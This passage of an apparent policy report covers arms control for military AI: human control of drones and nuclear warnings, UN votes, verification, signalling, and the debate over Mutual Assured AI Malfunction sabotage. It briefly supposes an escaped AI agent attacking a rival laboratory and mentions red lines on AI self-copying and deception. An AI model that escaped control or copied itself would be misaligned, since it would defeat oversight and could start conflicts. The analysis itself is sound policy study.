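| Missile defence | Yes, by switching it on | Often too slow | For a few seconds | Rarely in time |
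| Drone swarm after launch | Yes | Only with enough operators and working radio links | Only while the links work | The plan, but not each choice |
| Cyber operation | Yes | Not if the program spreads by itself | Only if its designers made that possible | Often not how far it will spread |
| Nuclear warning system | No, an alarm does | Yes, a person decides | Yes, until launch | This is the main problem |

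A missile that flies at 800 metres a second and is first detected 20 kilometres from a ship arrives 25 seconds later. Since 1980, American warships have carried the Phalanx, a gun that can find and fire at incoming missiles by itself. If the promise covered "any military decisions", the US Navy would break it whenever a captain left the gun in automatic mode. The presidents must therefore have meant either to exclude such defences or to count switching them on as human involvement. Either reading is sensible for a gun that protects one ship, but a system that automatically shot down aircraft over a whole country would be much more serious.

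Suppose an army launches 200 drones, which each find a target within the same five minutes, and an operator needs 20 seconds to check a target. Checking them all takes 4,000 seconds, so the army would need 14 operators working without a pause. If the enemy jams the radio, no approvals reach the drones, and the army has to give up the attack or let the drones decide. This choice has already pushed both sides in Ukraine towards drones that can finish an attack alone. The same software may guide one drone hitting a truck, which isn't a major operation, and 200 drones hitting an air base, which surely is.

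People may learn only afterwards that a cyber operation was major. An officer who approves a break-in at one electricity company may not expect it to black out a province. If an AI agent chooses its own route through the network, the officer has approved even less of the operation than he thinks.

The warning system matters most for catastrophic risk. A state could fully keep its 2024 promise of human control even if its commander added almost no independent judgment to the system's warnings. Suppose a system raises a false alarm about once every ten years, and the chance of a real surprise attack is 1 in 1,000 each year. Over 1,000 years, it would produce about 100 false alarms and one real one. About 99 percent of its alarms would be false, yet it would seem very reliable to an officer who had seen no alarms in nine years.

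In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of five incoming American missiles to be false, partly because he knew the warning satellites were new and thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. An officer who sees only a recommendation to launch and a confidence score has no such reasons for doubt. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for people. He also said that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. A military that values AI for its speed will be tempted to reduce the time people have to think.

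A promise about that part would be more useful than a promise that humans will be "involved". For example, the two governments could agree that no leader will act on an alarm until a different kind of sensor has confirmed it. The United States has long checked satellite warnings against ground radar.

### What other governments have signed

The other attempts at rules for military AI involve many more countries, and they have lost support from the United States over time:

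| Text or vote | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| US Political Declaration, November 2023 | Wrote it | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN committee vote on autonomous weapons, November 2023 | For | Abstained | Against |
| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
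| UN vote on autonomous weapons, December 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against |
| UN vote on AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | Against | Not among those against | Against |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN committee vote on autonomous weapons, October 2026 | Against | Abstained | Against |

The Netherlands and South Korea started REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain. The first two summits each produced a non-binding text that about 60 countries endorsed. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration.

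The American Political Declaration of 2023 asks armed forces to test AI systems throughout their use, train the people who operate them and be able to switch off a system that misbehaves. Nearly 60 countries have endorsed it. An early draft also called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, but the final version dropped this. The Seoul blueprint contained very similar words, and China declined to endorse it. Two months later in Lima, Xi accepted a sentence that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. One possible reason for the narrower wording is that "informing" a decision would include the warning systems, where AI is most useful and perhaps most dangerous.

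In December 2025, the UN General Assembly called for human control and oversight of nuclear command and communications systems. The vote was 118 to 9 with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The United States, Russia, Britain and France were among the nine that voted against. Britain, France and the United States had declared in 2022 that they keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, so they were probably objecting to the resolution's scope, or to its mention of eliminating nuclear weapons, rather than to human control itself. India, another nuclear power, said in October 2026 that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

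On the same day in 2025, the Assembly voted 167 to 5, with five abstentions, for informal talks on military AI in general. The United States and Russia opposed even these talks, while China neither opposed them nor abstained.

The United States went from supporting to opposing UN resolutions on autonomous weapons. CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons* gives the 2023 result as 164 to 5, with Russia against and China abstaining. The United States voted in favour that year. In 2024 the First Committee passed another resolution by 161 to 3, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). By October 2026 the United States was one of five countries against, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus.

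That vote is less informative about autonomous weapons than it seems. The United States opposed six resolutions on conventional arms that day and was alone in opposing four of them, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026). One of the four was about illegal trade in small arms, which the committee had agreed on without a vote in earlier years.

### The weapons convention and Russia

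The negotiations on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. Its separate protocols cover particular weapons, and one banned blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had used them in war. The members ended their review conference in the early hours of 21 November 2026, a few hours after Bessent's interview, without agreeing to negotiate a new protocol.

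The conference instead told a group of government experts to write an "instrument" by 2028 and to recommend whether it should be binding. This is some progress, because the experts had previously been asked only to collect elements for such a text. The fullest account is 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from a Japanese news site that worked from the conference documents. The United States had proposed a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that armed forces could adapt such a text as the technology changed, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries wanted a draft protocol within a year.

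In September 2026 the experts agreed on elements that include several kinds of human control, but they did not choose between them. Under these elements, states should operate autonomous weapons under a responsible chain of command, limit their targets, area and time, and be able to stop them where feasible. States should also guard against "automation bias", or trusting a machine too much. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, the experts could not agree on any actual prohibition and only restated general principles of the law of war. A ban on weapons that behave unpredictably had wide support but is not in the text.

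The experts' definition covers weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator. It therefore also excludes software that recommends a nuclear launch to a president, however much the president depends on that software.

Russia has been the most consistent opponent. It voted against the resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026, and argues that existing law is enough. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says Russia's opposition weakened the outcome in Geneva. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* names the United States and Israel as opponents too. The final document doesn't record who objected to what, so this account of which countries were responsible relies on press reports. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so any one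 of these countries can also block a binding text in 2028.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument "is still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). That is true, but a protocol binds only the countries that join it, and those with the most advanced military AI are the least interested in joining.

Trump, Xi and Putin had a simpler opportunity on 19 November, when they met in Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. It repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks. Its other points concern UN reform, fuel supplies and the immunity of officials, but not AI (Ozimek, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, 2026). The three leaders could have added the sentence from Lima and so brought in Russia, which has never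 made that promise to the United States or China. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

### Two identical drones

If all three countries did sign a strict rule that a person must approve every target, an American inspector might visit a Chinese air base and see two drones from the same production line, with the same camera, chip and warhead. The drones differ only in one setting in a file, which determines whether a drone needs an operator's approval before it fires or fires as soon as its software's confidence score is high enough.

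Suppose an inspector reads the file on every drone at a base and confirms that all 5,000 require human approval. That evening, after she has flown home, a technician sends the drones an update, and ten minutes later none of them requires it. Even an accurate inspection can't show whether the drones will still require approval the next day.

Breaking a commitment to human control of military AI takes ten minutes, whereas a secret training run may take months, which gives the other side a chance to notice it in time. The X-ray device used to verify the INF Treaty worked because nobody could change a missile's width overnight.

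Engineers could make each drone transmit a fingerprint of its software at regular intervals. But a drone that transmits in wartime gives away its position, and a military would not want an enemy to know which software version its weapons were running. Even a perfect fingerprint would show only that the software asks for human approval. The operator might still have only two seconds to answer, or a button that approves every request.

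Observing an attack also does little to show whether a person or a machine chose the target, since the explosion looks the same in both cases. The one exception is when the defenders have jammed every radio link and the drones still hit 200 moving vehicles. The defenders can then be fairly sure that nobody approved those targets one by one. But by then the two countries are at war, and evidence that one side broke its promise is of little use except in helping the other decide whether to do the same.

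Nuclear command is just as hard for outsiders to inspect. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which Western experts described publicly only after the Cold War. According to a 1993 account by the American analyst Bruce Blair, the leadership could switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and the links to Moscow were cut, a few officers in a bunker would gain the authority to launch. Since people would still have given the final order, a Soviet leader could have made the Lima promise truthfully. But Washington would not have learned from it that the system existed, or that only a few officers would have had a short time to catch a false signal before a launch.

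### What a government can still show

A rival can't see the setting, but it can learn a good deal about the armed force that uses it, most easily from published doctrine. A Pentagon directive of January 2023 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and a review by senior officials before development of certain autonomous weapons. Chinese analysts can't confirm that the Pentagon obeys the directive, but they can look for contradictions between it and training manuals, budget requests and testimony to Congress. China has published nothing comparable for its own forces, so American analysts have much less to compare.

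The two militaries could also explain how they test and review a system. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its members, including China and Russia, to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. The United States hasn't joined it but carries out such reviews. Officers could describe how they measure false alarms in a warning system, or how they train people to overrule it, without revealing how well the system performs, and the other side would learn something even from a vague answer.

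Advance notice of military exercises has a good precedent. In Stockholm in 1986, 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, agreed to announce exercises of more than 13,000 troops at least 42 days ahead and to invite observers to the larger ones. A similar rule could cover large drone exercises near the other side's forces. The notice could also state what the drones will do if they lose contact with their operators, such as return home or circle. An opposing commander who saw them behave differently would then have a reason to ask questions.

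Records could help after an accident. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Several crew members had reported that the plane was descending towards them. The ship's data tapes showed that the plane had been climbing, and the US Navy said so in the censored report it published. A drone's log could similarly show what the software recommended, who approved it and how many seconds they took. But the United States held the *Vincennes* tapes, so Iran had to take the Navy's word for what they showed. If a government handed over a digital fingerprint of its logs the same day, as it might with test reports, it couldn't rewrite them later without being caught.

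Exchanges like these are confidence-building measures, steps that lower the risk of misreading a rival without limiting what it can do. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed several in *AI and International Stability* (2021). They include an agreement for autonomous ships and aircraft modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, signals that a vehicle is operating by itself, and areas where neither side would send such vehicles. All of these concern behaviour that a captain can see from the bridge, so they avoid the drone problem. Horowitz and Scharre also suggested keeping nuclear weapons off uncrewed vehicles. That rule would at least concern hardware, but Russia would have to give up Poseidon, the uncrewed nuclear-armed torpedo it is developing.

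Sarah Shoker, Andrew Reddie and colleagues discuss further measures in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop held by OpenAI and a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. These include hotlines, sharing information about incidents, published descriptions of models, labels for AI-generated content, joint testing and exercises, and shared data for evaluations. Most of them concern general-purpose models rather than weapons. The exercises look the most useful here. American and Chinese officers could play through a false missile warning together and find out how long each side thinks a person needs to question a machine. Such games would also produce concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war, which Liao complains are still few.

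### Is an uncheckable promise worth making?

One argument for a public promise of human control is that armed forces change more slowly than software. A technician can switch off the approval step in ten minutes, but an air force that has spent ten years training its crews to approve targets has no practice in fighting without their approval. A public promise also helps an engineer who wants to keep the approval step in a new design, or a lawyer who objects to removing it, because they can point to what the president said.

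Governments have kept some promises without inspectors. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas but provided no way to check anyone's stocks. Britain and Germany both had plenty of gas in the Second World War and didn't use it against each other on the battlefield. Japan did use gas in China, which had little means of retaliating in kind. The ban seems to have worked mainly where the victim could retaliate. Victims always knew about a gas attack, but a country attacked by drones may never learn whether a person approved the targets.

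The argument against such a promise is that it restrains only the honest side. A country that broke the rule could fly the swarm of 200 drones without the 14 operators and working radio links that a country keeping it would need. The United States has courts, journalists and an elected Congress that might expose a breach, so American officials fear that theirs would be the side that kept the rule. A Chinese officer might point to the American targeting in Iran, which outsiders cannot check. Each side would suspect the other of cheating and might cheat for that reason.

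The strength of this objection depends on how much a country would lose by keeping its promise while its rival cheats. Having a person approve every target could lose a battle, so a strict promise about drones is a bad one to make without checks. Bessent's wording about launching operations would sacrifice almost nothing and change almost nothing, since neither country is likely to let software start a war. For nuclear weapons, the sacrifice is small and the danger is extreme. A country whose submarines would survive a first strike loses little by giving a person another ten minutes to judge whether an alarm is false, even if its rival has made the same promise and is lying.

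## Trust, enforcement and the response to a breach

A government that relies on a promise it can't check is trusting that its rival would rather keep the deal than exploit it. Inspectors supply evidence about the rival's conduct rather than its motives. A rival may keep to a cap on training runs for two years because it wants the cap or because its new chip factory isn't ready, and the inspectors' reports would look the same in both cases.

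### Gestures a cheat wouldn't make

A state that plans to cheat will still say that it can be trusted. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) argues that states can instead reassure each other with costly signals. This works if trustworthy states will take bigger risks than untrustworthy ones to reach mutual cooperation, because a signal can then be risky enough to deter an untrustworthy state but not a trustworthy one.

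The payoff table used earlier for racing and restraint gives an example. Suppose an honest state and a cheat are each racing a rival that would stop if it believed they were acting in good faith. The honest state fears a disaster more (L = 250) and would stop too, so its payoff would rise from −22.5 to −2.5, a gain of 20. The cheat fears a disaster less (L = 100) and would keep racing alone, so its payoff would rise from −9 to 4, a gain of 13. Only the honest state would gain overall from a gesture that lowers its payoff by 15, so making that gesture identifies it as honest, while a gesture that lowers the payoff by 5 proves nothing because either state would make it.

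Advanced AI makes this harder, as Patell and Guest (2026) explain in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive AI advantage to threaten their survival. The advantage might be so valuable that an aggressive state would make almost any sacrifice to appear restrained, then exploit the advantage later. If the cheat in the example gained an advantage of 20 instead of 10 from racing alone, it would gain 23 from being believed. This is more than the honest state gains, so rivals could not tell the two apart by any gesture. But rivals don't know whether such an advantage is possible, or whether the United States would get it or abuse it. A gesture may only need to reduce their fear enough to make a preventive attack look like a bad idea.

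Kydd applied his theory to Mikhail Gorbachev. In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, where a government planning to invade West Germany would have wanted to keep them.

In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. Real audiences may be harder to persuade. In two survey experiments about the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, reported in *Price of Peace* (2020), the Americans most likely to change their minds were those who needed reassurance least, so the signals pushed opinions further apart.

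By Kydd's test, publishing safety results is a weak signal of trustworthiness. A company can publish only its favorable results, and a government can be open about a public model while keeping a military one secret. Publishing an embarrassing result is more convincing, though it is still better evidence of the company's trustworthiness than of the state's.

Accepting inspectors first is much better, because a state that is cheating would expose its violation as well as the secrets an honest state would expose. In 1986 the Soviet Union let American scientists working with a private environmental group set up seismometers near its nuclear test site in Kazakhstan, although no treaty required it. Either government could invite the other to count the chips in one large data centre. The visiting government should choose the site, since a cheating host would offer one where it had nothing to hide.

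Delaying a model costs money and may shrink a lead, but a company that postpones only the public release can still use the model to build the next one. Timing also matters. Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests for about 18 months from August 1985, while the United States continued testing. The Reagan administration dismissed the halt as propaganda, partly because the Soviet Union had just finished a busy series of tests. Beijing could dismiss an American pause in the same way if it began the week after a big training run ended. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model from the wider public in 2026, Dong saw a claim to the moral high ground as well as caution.

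Governments may not always need to make large sacrifices to reassure their rivals. Yoder and Spaniel (2022) argue in *Costly Concealment* that a state can reassure others by maintaining a cooperative public position, because a hostile state that did the same would have to hide its real policy, which is burdensome. On this view, Xi's repeated calls for human control of AI are some evidence of China's intentions. They are probably weaker evidence than the same calls from a more open government would be, since China already keeps most of its military planning secret.

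### What each side suspects

Many people in China suspect that American talk about safety is a way of containing their country. Dong argues that terms such as "responsible scaling" and "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy that protect selected companies and give export controls "a respectable name". Dong also complains that when an American model is judged safe, outsiders can't tell whether the developer made that judgment alone or with an independent institution.

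Both complaints have some basis. Washington cites catastrophic risks when it withholds chips, and American companies do most of their own safety testing. But British testers found weak safeguards in Chinese models, so concern about the safety of those models can be genuine even when it is commercially convenient.

Americans are most suspicious of the Chinese state's power over companies. Remler cites the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges all organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work, and the policy of "military-civil fusion", which is meant to give the armed forces access to civilian advances. He admits that practical obstacles slow this policy but thinks no Chinese company could refuse a request from the Communist Party. Beijing could therefore override a safety pledge from Alibaba, so the pledge would do little to reassure Washington. Remler also doubts that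 the two governments mean the same thing by safety, since a Chinese framework from 2025 lists "challenges to existing social order" as a safety risk.

Chinese analysts have made a similar judgement about American companies. According to research cited by Patell and Guest, Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of DeepMind, the Google-owned London laboratory that built a champion Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power. The US government has since awarded AI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

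Some Americans also suspect that China uses talks to gain time while its companies catch up. Guest and Williams mention a related complaint from US policymakers, that Washington has to make concessions just to get a dialogue. The AI agreements reached so far can't have given China much time, because they haven't required any American company to slow down. The suspicion would be more reasonable about a joint pause, during which Chinese engineers could study published American methods and build more chip factories.

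Dong thinks it is a mistake to put off cooperation until trust is rebuilt, since Cold War arms control didn't wait for trust. Independent tests that others can repeat would resolve the complaint about self-certification, but they wouldn't settle whether Washington's real aim is to hold China back, because that is a question about motives.

### Talks between people who can't promise anything

Track II dialogues let experts explore ideas that their governments aren't ready to discuss. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, run by the Safe AI Forum, have brought together senior Chinese and Western scientists since 2023 and produced the red lines on self-copying and deception described earlier. The Safe AI Forum also published the November 2026 paper on US-China verification.

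Guest and Williams warn that participants may reveal what their country's systems can do, sometimes deliberately because they believe it will build trust. But a scientist's frankness is a poor signal of a government's intentions, since the scientist faces most of the consequences.

The clearest institutional result is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces how a small group of Chinese experts with foreign contacts turned an international idea into the association. The association's leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

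CnAISDA is a network of existing bodies, with its centre at Tsinghua University. It calls itself China's counterpart to the American and British testing institutes but shows little sign of testing models itself, though several of its members do. Its main job is to represent China abroad. Singer and colleagues find its claim to government support credible, but its exact relationship with the government remains unclear. An American official can find the right people to talk to through CnAISDA, but can't assume that those people can commit Beijing to anything or inspect a company's best model.

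It is unclear how much the experts have influenced governments. Singer and colleagues see a speech by Xi as a sign that the group may be influencing China's leaders. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons fits what many experts had urged, but it came after official talks, so the unofficial talks may not have led to it. The lists that the two governments published in September 2026 contain none of the scientists' red lines. Neither government has said publicly whether CnAISDA will have a role in the incident channel.

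### Why a long future cuts both ways

No court can force the United States or China to keep a promise about AI, so each has to make cheating unattractive to the other. Repeated dealings help. In the payoff table at L = 100, a state that cheats gets 4 once and −9 in every later round, while a state that complies gets −1 every time. If δ is how much the next round counts compared with the present one, complying pays when

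−1 / (1 − δ) ≥ 4 − 9δ / (1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 5/13, or about 38 percent.

(The figure is the same as the detection rate needed earlier, because caring less about a future punishment has the same effect as a chance of escaping it.)

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepts this reasoning but points out that states have to agree on a deal before they can enforce it. There are always many possible deals, and the two sides prefer different ones. The longer a deal will last, the more its terms matter, and the more reason each side has to hold out for better ones.

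Suppose a cap on training runs could be worth 6 a year to Washington and 4 to Beijing, or the reverse, depending on its terms. Without a deal, both get 0. Beijing can accept the worse terms now, or hold out for a year, expecting Washington to give in after that. If any deal would end on a fixed date T years from now, Beijing gets 4T by accepting and 6(T − 1) by holding out, so holding out is better when T is more than three. Over two years, Beijing would get 8 by accepting and 6 by holding out, but over ten years it would get 40 by accepting and 54 by holding out. Washington faces the same choice, so both may refuse for years.

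This suggests starting with short agreements that the two sides can renew. The first US-Soviet limit on long-range missile launchers, in 1972, was meant to last only five years. But cheating becomes more tempting as an agreement nears its end. Expectations about AI can also weaken deterrence. If a government believes that one side will soon win permanently, it will place little value on future cooperation, so the threat of losing it won't deter cheating.

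### How much time a response has

The other government must detect a breach, decide how to respond and act before the breakout time runs out.

Suppose two states with equally good chips and methods have agreed to a cap. One starts a secret 90-day training run and needs another 60 days to finish and test the model, so it is ready on day 150. The other state discovers the run on day 45 and takes 30 days to decide. If it then starts its own run, its model is ready on day 225. The cheat's head start is

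time to detect + time to decide = 45 + 30 = 75 days.

That is less than the four to seven months by which open Chinese models have recently trailed American ones in cybersecurity. A government that can tolerate such a lag can respond adequately by racing again, but one that thinks 75 days would be decisive has to stop the run before day 150, because copying the cheat wouldn't solve the problem.

Thirty days is also optimistic for a decision. The United States publicly accused Russia in July 2014 of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but did not leave the treaty until August 2019. Two governments could save time by agreeing in advance on what counts as a breach, such as refusing an inspection for more than a week.

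### Suspension, chips and racing again

The mildest response is to suspend one's own side of the deal until the other complies. International law allows this after a serious breach of a treaty, and the suspension is easy to reverse. It works best when each side's restraint mainly benefits the other. Fearon gives the example of spy satellites, where each state implicitly threatens to shoot down its rival's satellites if the rival shoots down its own.

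Retaliating in kind makes little sense for safety rules. If China stopped checking whether its models could help someone make a virus, the United States would gain nothing by stopping too. Suspending the incident channel as punishment would cut off communication when both sides most needed it.

Denying chips would hurt a violator more directly, but the United States has already carried out most of this threat against China for other reasons. A penalty deters only if compliance would avoid it, so the United States would first have to sell China chips that it wouldn't want to lose. That would mix safety with trade bargaining, which several experts want to keep separate. An export ban also doesn't affect chips already installed, so it would come too late to stop a 90-day run. China could retaliate with its controls on rare-earth metals, which disrupted foreign car factories in 2025.

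Threatening to race again requires no new sanctions, but not every government can do it credibly. In the payoff table, a state that fears a disaster enough (L = 400) does better by holding back even when its rival races. Its threat isn't believable, so it would need another way to deter cheating.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Great powers would threaten to sabotage any rival project that came close to giving one state sole control of superintelligence. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the sabotage would disable a project before it succeeded, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack.

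The argument has four premises:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate its rivals, perhaps even by overcoming their nuclear deterrents.
2. Its rivals will understand this and won't trust promises of good behaviour.
3. They can see the project in time and are able to damage it.
4. The threat of damage makes a bid for dominance unattractive, without starting a war.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question the first premise. They argue that AI may improve too gradually for anyone to get far ahead, that China might steal the leading model, and that states could protect their nuclear forces well enough to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research carried out entirely by AI, could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Present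 lags can't settle this dispute, because it is about whether the pace of AI progress will change.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that leaders would be confident enough in the danger to attack, because governments treat training a model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already prepare attacks on rivals' computers and that norms will change as officials understand the stakes. They also say states cannot trust a rival with superintelligence. Patell and Guest object that states could earn some trust by showing restraint.

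The third premise has attracted the most detailed criticism. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that chips and data centres are an imperfect guide to progress. DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials because better methods had reduced the computing it needed. Breakthroughs may come faster than spies can report them, and the work is spread across many laboratories. Spying on a project can also help the spy's own country build the same thing. The United States might attack needlessly after seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service, or fail to attack because it missed a new design. Each side, knowing that the other might strike on weak evidence, has a reason to strike first.

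Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They want inspections and other transparency measures to reduce the risk. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this answer is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to win access for inspectors, but a state needs that access before it can tell when to carry out the threat. The criticism seems right if there is no agreement, but if the two governments had already agreed to count chips and admit inspectors, access would not depend on the threat.

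A deterrent also needs a line that the rival knows not to cross. The proposal's main example is fully autonomous AI research, but MIRI warns that companies will approach it gradually, with no obvious moment to object. By the time they reach it, it may also be very late, because the same agents that write ordinary software might soon be able to build a weapon against a nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and Khoja expect autonomous AI research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that vague lines can work. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack, and nobody has taken down the US power grid, even though the exact threshold is unclear.

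The comparison is helpful only up to a point, because a national blackout is a single event that everyone would notice, whereas the share of research done by AI can rise from 20 to 30 percent without any visible change. An agreement would be a better place to draw a line, because it could name something inspectors can count. MIRI prefers earlier lines, at chip factories or large concentrations of computing power.

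Sabotage may also fail to stop a determined state. According to MIRI, the Stuxnet computer worm probably affected only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges within its reach, and an AI developer can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. In war games that MIRI describes, sabotage by both sides slowed their projects but never halted them. RAND researchers add that a state that gives in to the threat loses its programme anyway, so it might as well carry on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is still useful if it only slows a rival, makes it spend money on protection and reveals how far it will go, which is a more modest claim than that sabotage can prevent superintelligence.

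The most serious objection to sabotage is that it could lead to war. Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 US nuclear policy review as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might decide that sabotaging an American project was too risky. *Against racing to AGI* notes that if projects were well protected against hackers, missiles would be the only way to stop them. Hendrycks and Khoja propose that states begin with mild interference, escalate in steps, and discuss their limits beforehand. They see sabotage as self-defence against a bid for total power.

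*Superintelligence Strategy* says that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) doesn't depend on the victim knowing who attacked. Sabotage may do its damage either way, but the victim's uncertainty creates another risk. If great powers routinely threatened sabotage, a Chinese laboratory hit by an escaped American AI agent would probably assume the attack was deliberate.

MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) depends on AI projects staying vulnerable, whereas two RAND proposals favor resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) would strengthen AI systems and infrastructure to discourage conflict. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience protects better than MAIM against accidents and hasty attacks, but it gives the parties to an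 agreement no way to stop one of them from cheating.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the simplest form of MAIM needs no treaty, though more stable forms include verification and enforcement. MAIM makes more sense as a last resort behind an agreement than as a substitute for one. A state that had found an undeclared training run and been refused an inspection would have much better grounds for interfering than a state acting on a satellite photograph, but it would still be risking a war.

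### Promises that rest on two leaders

A signal of what a government wants today may be poor evidence of what its successor will want. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem. It can arise without an election, because the same leaders may want different things once they have more power. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit.

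Good verification can do little to keep a country in an agreement, as the Iran deal shows. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was complying with the deal's nuclear limits, yet Trump took the United States out of it in May 2018. A treaty would be somewhat sturdier because it would need the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, but in 2019 Trump also left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the Senate had approved in 1988.

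Beijing has to consider that Trump's term ends in January 2029. Xi faces no term limit, so Washington may expect more continuity from China. But he is 73, and a system that depends so much on one man could change direction quickly after him. The understanding may not last even while both leaders are still in office. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), published the day after the Shenzhen meeting, reports analysts' view that new chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and shifting politics in Washington could test it.

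Guardrails that depend on two presidents can be agreed quickly but are easily lost. Patell and Guest note that a commitment may only need to last until the strategic situation changes. It still has to survive short periods of tension between the two presidents. The Incidents at Sea Agreement outlasted both Nixon's presidency and the Soviet Union, probably in part because naval officers ran it and met every year. Operators of the Moscow-Washington hotline exchanged test messages every hour, whoever was in office. Washington and Beijing could set up the same routine for the incident channel before 2029, and once it was running it would need no further decision from either president.
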